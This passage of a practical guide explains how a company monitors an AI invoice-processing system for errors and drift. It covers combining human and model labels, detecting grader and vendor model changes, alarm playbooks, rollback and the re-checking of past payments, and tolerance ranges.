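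A long quiet period slows detection. After 1,000 invoices at the normal rate, the balance has typically shrunk to about 1 cent, and detecting a rise to 3% then takes roughly 1,350 more invoices. The team can restore the balance to $1 whenever it falls below that. Alarms then come sooner, but the 5% limit no longer covers the system's whole life, and false alarms will occasionally occur.

### Combining human and model labels

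Human checks are expensive, while a model can grade every output for cents but makes errors of its own. Prediction-powered inference combines human checks with model grades. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Merad, Martinon and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, an open-source library with ten estimators of this kind and a monitor for live systems.

Suppose clerks check 500 of the 8,000 accepted invoices, and a second model grades all of them. The model flags 2.5% of the 7,500 invoices that no clerk has checked. Among the 500 checked invoices, it flags 12 (2.4%), but the clerks find only 8 errors (1.6%). The basic estimator adds the average difference between human and model labels to the model's rate:

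2.5% + (1.6% − 2.4%) = 1.7%.

The grader flags too many invoices in both groups, so its bias cancels out. A refined version starts with the human result and gives the model's evidence a weight, *λ*:

1.6% + *λ* × (2.5% − 2.4%).

Setting *λ* to 1 gives the basic estimate, and setting it to 0 leaves the grader out. The software chooses the *λ* that makes the estimate most precise, so with enough data, including a useless grader doesn't make the estimate less precise.

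How much a good grader helps depends on *ρ*, the correlation between its labels and the human ones. With the best *λ*, *n* human labels and *N* further model labels are as informative as

*n* / (1 − *ρ*² × *N*/(*N* + *n*))

human labels alone. The library's test on real data used 568 conversations with AI assistants that experts had already rated as safe or risky. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called about 65.5% of them risky, compared with 52.5% for the experts. Even so, 100 human labels combined with its grades were worth 143 to 157 human labels.

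The gain may be smaller for invoices because errors are much rarer. If a grader catches 60% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of correct invoices, 400 human labels are worth about 540. If the grader wrongly flags 5%, the same labels are worth only about 430.

The method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same source, that nobody trained the grader on them, and that the human labels are correct. Using last year's human labels to correct this month's grades would break the first assumption. Merad and colleagues recommend at least 50 human labels in each batch, but 50 is too few for rare errors. At a 1.5% error rate, 47% of 50-label batches would contain no errors.

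GLIDE's monitor averages the estimated error rates of all batches so far and calculates a lower limit that accounts for repeated checks. It raises an alarm when this limit exceeds a preset threshold. The method comes from *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026).

Merad and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated streams of 50 batches, each with 500 outputs and 50 human labels. When nothing changed, a method that tested each batch separately exceeded its permitted rate of false results before the stream ended, while GLIDE's monitor stayed within it. When the error rate jumped, GLIDE's monitor detected the jump more often and sooner than a monitor that used only the human labels. The simulated grader's correlation with the truth stayed the same throughout, but a real grader's might change on a new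 type of invoice.

Averaging the whole history also makes the monitor slow to detect a change after a long stable period. If the error rate is 1.5% for 12 months and then doubles, the running average takes six more months to reach 2%. An average of only the last three months reaches it in one. The researchers acknowledge this delay and suggest averaging only recent data, at least for companies that need to catch new problems quickly.

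### When the grader changes

The grading model can drift too. If its vendor makes it stricter, scores fall and the invoice model seems to have got worse. Li separates the two explanations with an anchor set, a fixed group of outputs that people have already graded. The current grader regularly regrades them. Changes in the invoice model can't affect the anchor set, so a shift in its grades means the grader has changed.

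Li tested this with a real change of grader, from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash. The monitor detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When Li gave the grader a stricter prompt, the monitor identified the cause correctly in 110 of 120 runs, and in all 240 runs on a second task. The grader has to score the anchors often enough, or the false decline in live scores will raise an alarm first.

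### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

For some tasks, a company can eventually check the model's output against the actual result, such as a sales forecast against actual sales or an expected expense against the supplier's bill. COSO gives the example of a forecasting model that the company retrains or rolls back when the forecast error exceeds the tolerance for two periods in a row.

Waiting for a second consecutive monthly breach before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift. If chance alone breaches the tolerance in 5% of months, false alarms occur every 20 months on average under a one-month rule and every 35 years under a two-month rule. But if real drift breaches it in 65% of months, the average wait for an alarm grows from about a month and a half to almost four months.

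The company can also compare the model with a simple forecast, such as last year's figure. If both get worse together, the world has probably changed, and an older version of the model is unlikely to help.

In a case COSO calls "The Vanishing Accrual", an accounting team's supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing. An accrual is an expense that a company records before the invoice arrives. If the supplier used to bill $3,000 a month and now bills $9,000 a quarter, the company still has to record $3,000 each month. The model recorded nothing, so there was no wrong output for anyone to check.

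The team added alerts for changes in billing patterns, a month-end review of the model's logic by the controller (the head of accounting), and variance limits that trigger an immediate investigation. A 5% limit on total monthly expenses of $400,000 would not flag a missing $3,000, but a limit for each supplier would.

COSO's expense-monitoring example uses precision, the share of flagged expenses that are improper, and recall, the share of improper expenses that the model flags. If either falls below a set level in a month, the company retrains the model. The invented figures below, for 10,000 expenses of which 100 are improper, show why the company needs both measures.

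| | Flagged | Flagged and improper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before drift | 80 | 60 | 75% | 60% |
| After drift | 40 | 36 | 90% | 36% |

After the drift, investigators have half as many cases and a larger share of those cases turn out to be improper, but the model misses 64 improper expenses instead of 40. Investigators can calculate precision from their results, but to measure recall they also have to check expenses the model didn't flag. The share of unflagged expenses that are improper rises only from 0.40% to 0.64%, so detecting the change would take a simple random sample of about 5,000. Planting known improper expenses and counting how many the model flags would take less work.

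### Detecting unannounced changes by a vendor

A customer can test whether a model has changed even without seeing inside it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for very short prompts to which a model gives more than one answer even at a temperature of zero. On such a prompt, the two most probable tokens are almost equally likely, so even a tiny change to the model tends to make it output the same one every time.

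The researchers used up to five such prompts for each of 53 model services. They first collected 50 answers per prompt as a reference, then three new answers per prompt every day for 23 days. Eight services showed lasting changes. A public log confirmed one case, in which the hosting company Together AI had replaced one Mistral model with another. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 a year per service.

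The sample contained only inexpensive services, so the result may not apply to leading models. A wider search found at least one suitable prompt for 78% of 131 services. The earlier method that tracked 189 services needs token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues could get these from only 23% of the services they reached on OpenRouter, a gateway to many vendors.

Resellers may also serve a different model from the one they advertise. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by asking about facts at the edge of its knowledge, where it repeats characteristic wrong answers. Of 28 services tested on six platforms, 7 were inconsistent with the advertised model. An audit of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

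Neither method shows whether a company's invoices are now less accurate, so a company that detects a change should rerun the reference test set that day. Companies should also check that their contracts allow such tests, because Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers had terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

### What an alarm should trigger

COSO recommends explicit triggers for retraining, reconfiguration or rollback, and a playbook that matches common failures to responses agreed in advance. The invoice team's might look like this:

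| Signal | First response | Who orders it |
|---|---|---|
| More errors on the reference test set | Restore the last approved configuration | The configuration's owner, or whoever is on duty |
| More errors on live faxes | Send all faxes to clerks | The review supervisor |
| A sudden drop in the review queue | Check 200 more accepted invoices | The person who draws the monthly sample |
| A missing or unusual supplier expense | Investigate before closing the accounts | The controller |
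| Clerks catch fewer planted errors | Add a second reviewer for large payments | The finance manager |

Rollback helps only if the model or a setting caused the problem. The previous version will be just as wrong about a supplier's new billing schedule, and restoring an old document index would make the system's information even more outdated.

The team also has to keep the pause small enough to manage. Checking all 8,000 accepted invoices by hand would take 533 hours a month, and the two clerks have 200 hours, most of them already in use. Pausing only the affected suppliers or document types is more realistic. If the team can't identify the affected group, it can hold payments that aren't due yet and check the urgent ones first.

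An alarm shouldn't automatically retrain or replace the model. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) describes a forecasting system in which the automatic response to alarms, rather than a lack of them, caused the damage. The researchers replayed the system's data through another type of sequential detector, which raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold they tried. The guarantees of sequential detectors depend on assumptions that real data may not meet, so before using one, a company should run it on past data from a period without drift and count the alarms.

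Once the team has confirmed the drift, it has to recheck past payments. If daily checks show that the vendor changed the model 18 days earlier, about 4,800 accepted invoices need rechecking. At $2 each, that costs $9,600. Without that date, the team has to go back at least to the last clean monthly sample, and perhaps further, since that sample could have missed the change. If the old version is still available, the team can run both versions on the same invoices, as in a shadow run, and have clerks check only those on which the answers differ. If they differ on 3% of the 4,800 invoices, clerks check 144, for $288. COSO also recommends logging each problem's cause, the correction and the follow-up test.

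### Tolerance ranges and the risk of excusing failure

COSO favours tolerance ranges over a single pass or fail, and these ranges can also cover explainability, cybersecurity and how fast the model changes. Separate ranges can expose a weakness that an average hides, such as the 15% error rate on faxes.

More measures also mean more false alarms. If six independent measures each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a given month, the chance of at least one that month is 26%. The team can cut the chance for each measure to 0.83%, but detecting a rise from 1.5% to 3% then takes about 840 invoices instead of 525.

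If the error rate stays at 2.6% for months, a manager may find it easier to raise the limit from 2.5% to 3% than to fix the system. Someone who doesn't run the system should therefore approve any change to a limit, with the reason and expected cost in writing. Good results on one measure, such as accurate invoice readings, shouldn't offset a breach on another, such as leaked bank details.

The company also has to decide what counts as being within tolerance when the evidence is thin. Eight errors in a sample of 400 give a measured rate of 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.6%. GLIDE's monitor raises an alarm only when there is strong evidence that a system has exceeded its tolerance, so the system can run above it for some time without an alarm. A release test that uses the upper end of the plausible range instead requires strong evidence that the system is within tolerance.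 A company can use both ends of the range, pausing the affected work when the lower end is above the tolerance and checking more invoices when only the upper end is.

An error within tolerance is still a wrong payment, and the company should correct any it finds. For some errors, such as an unauthorised change to a supplier's bank details, the tolerance should be zero, and a single case should stop the process.
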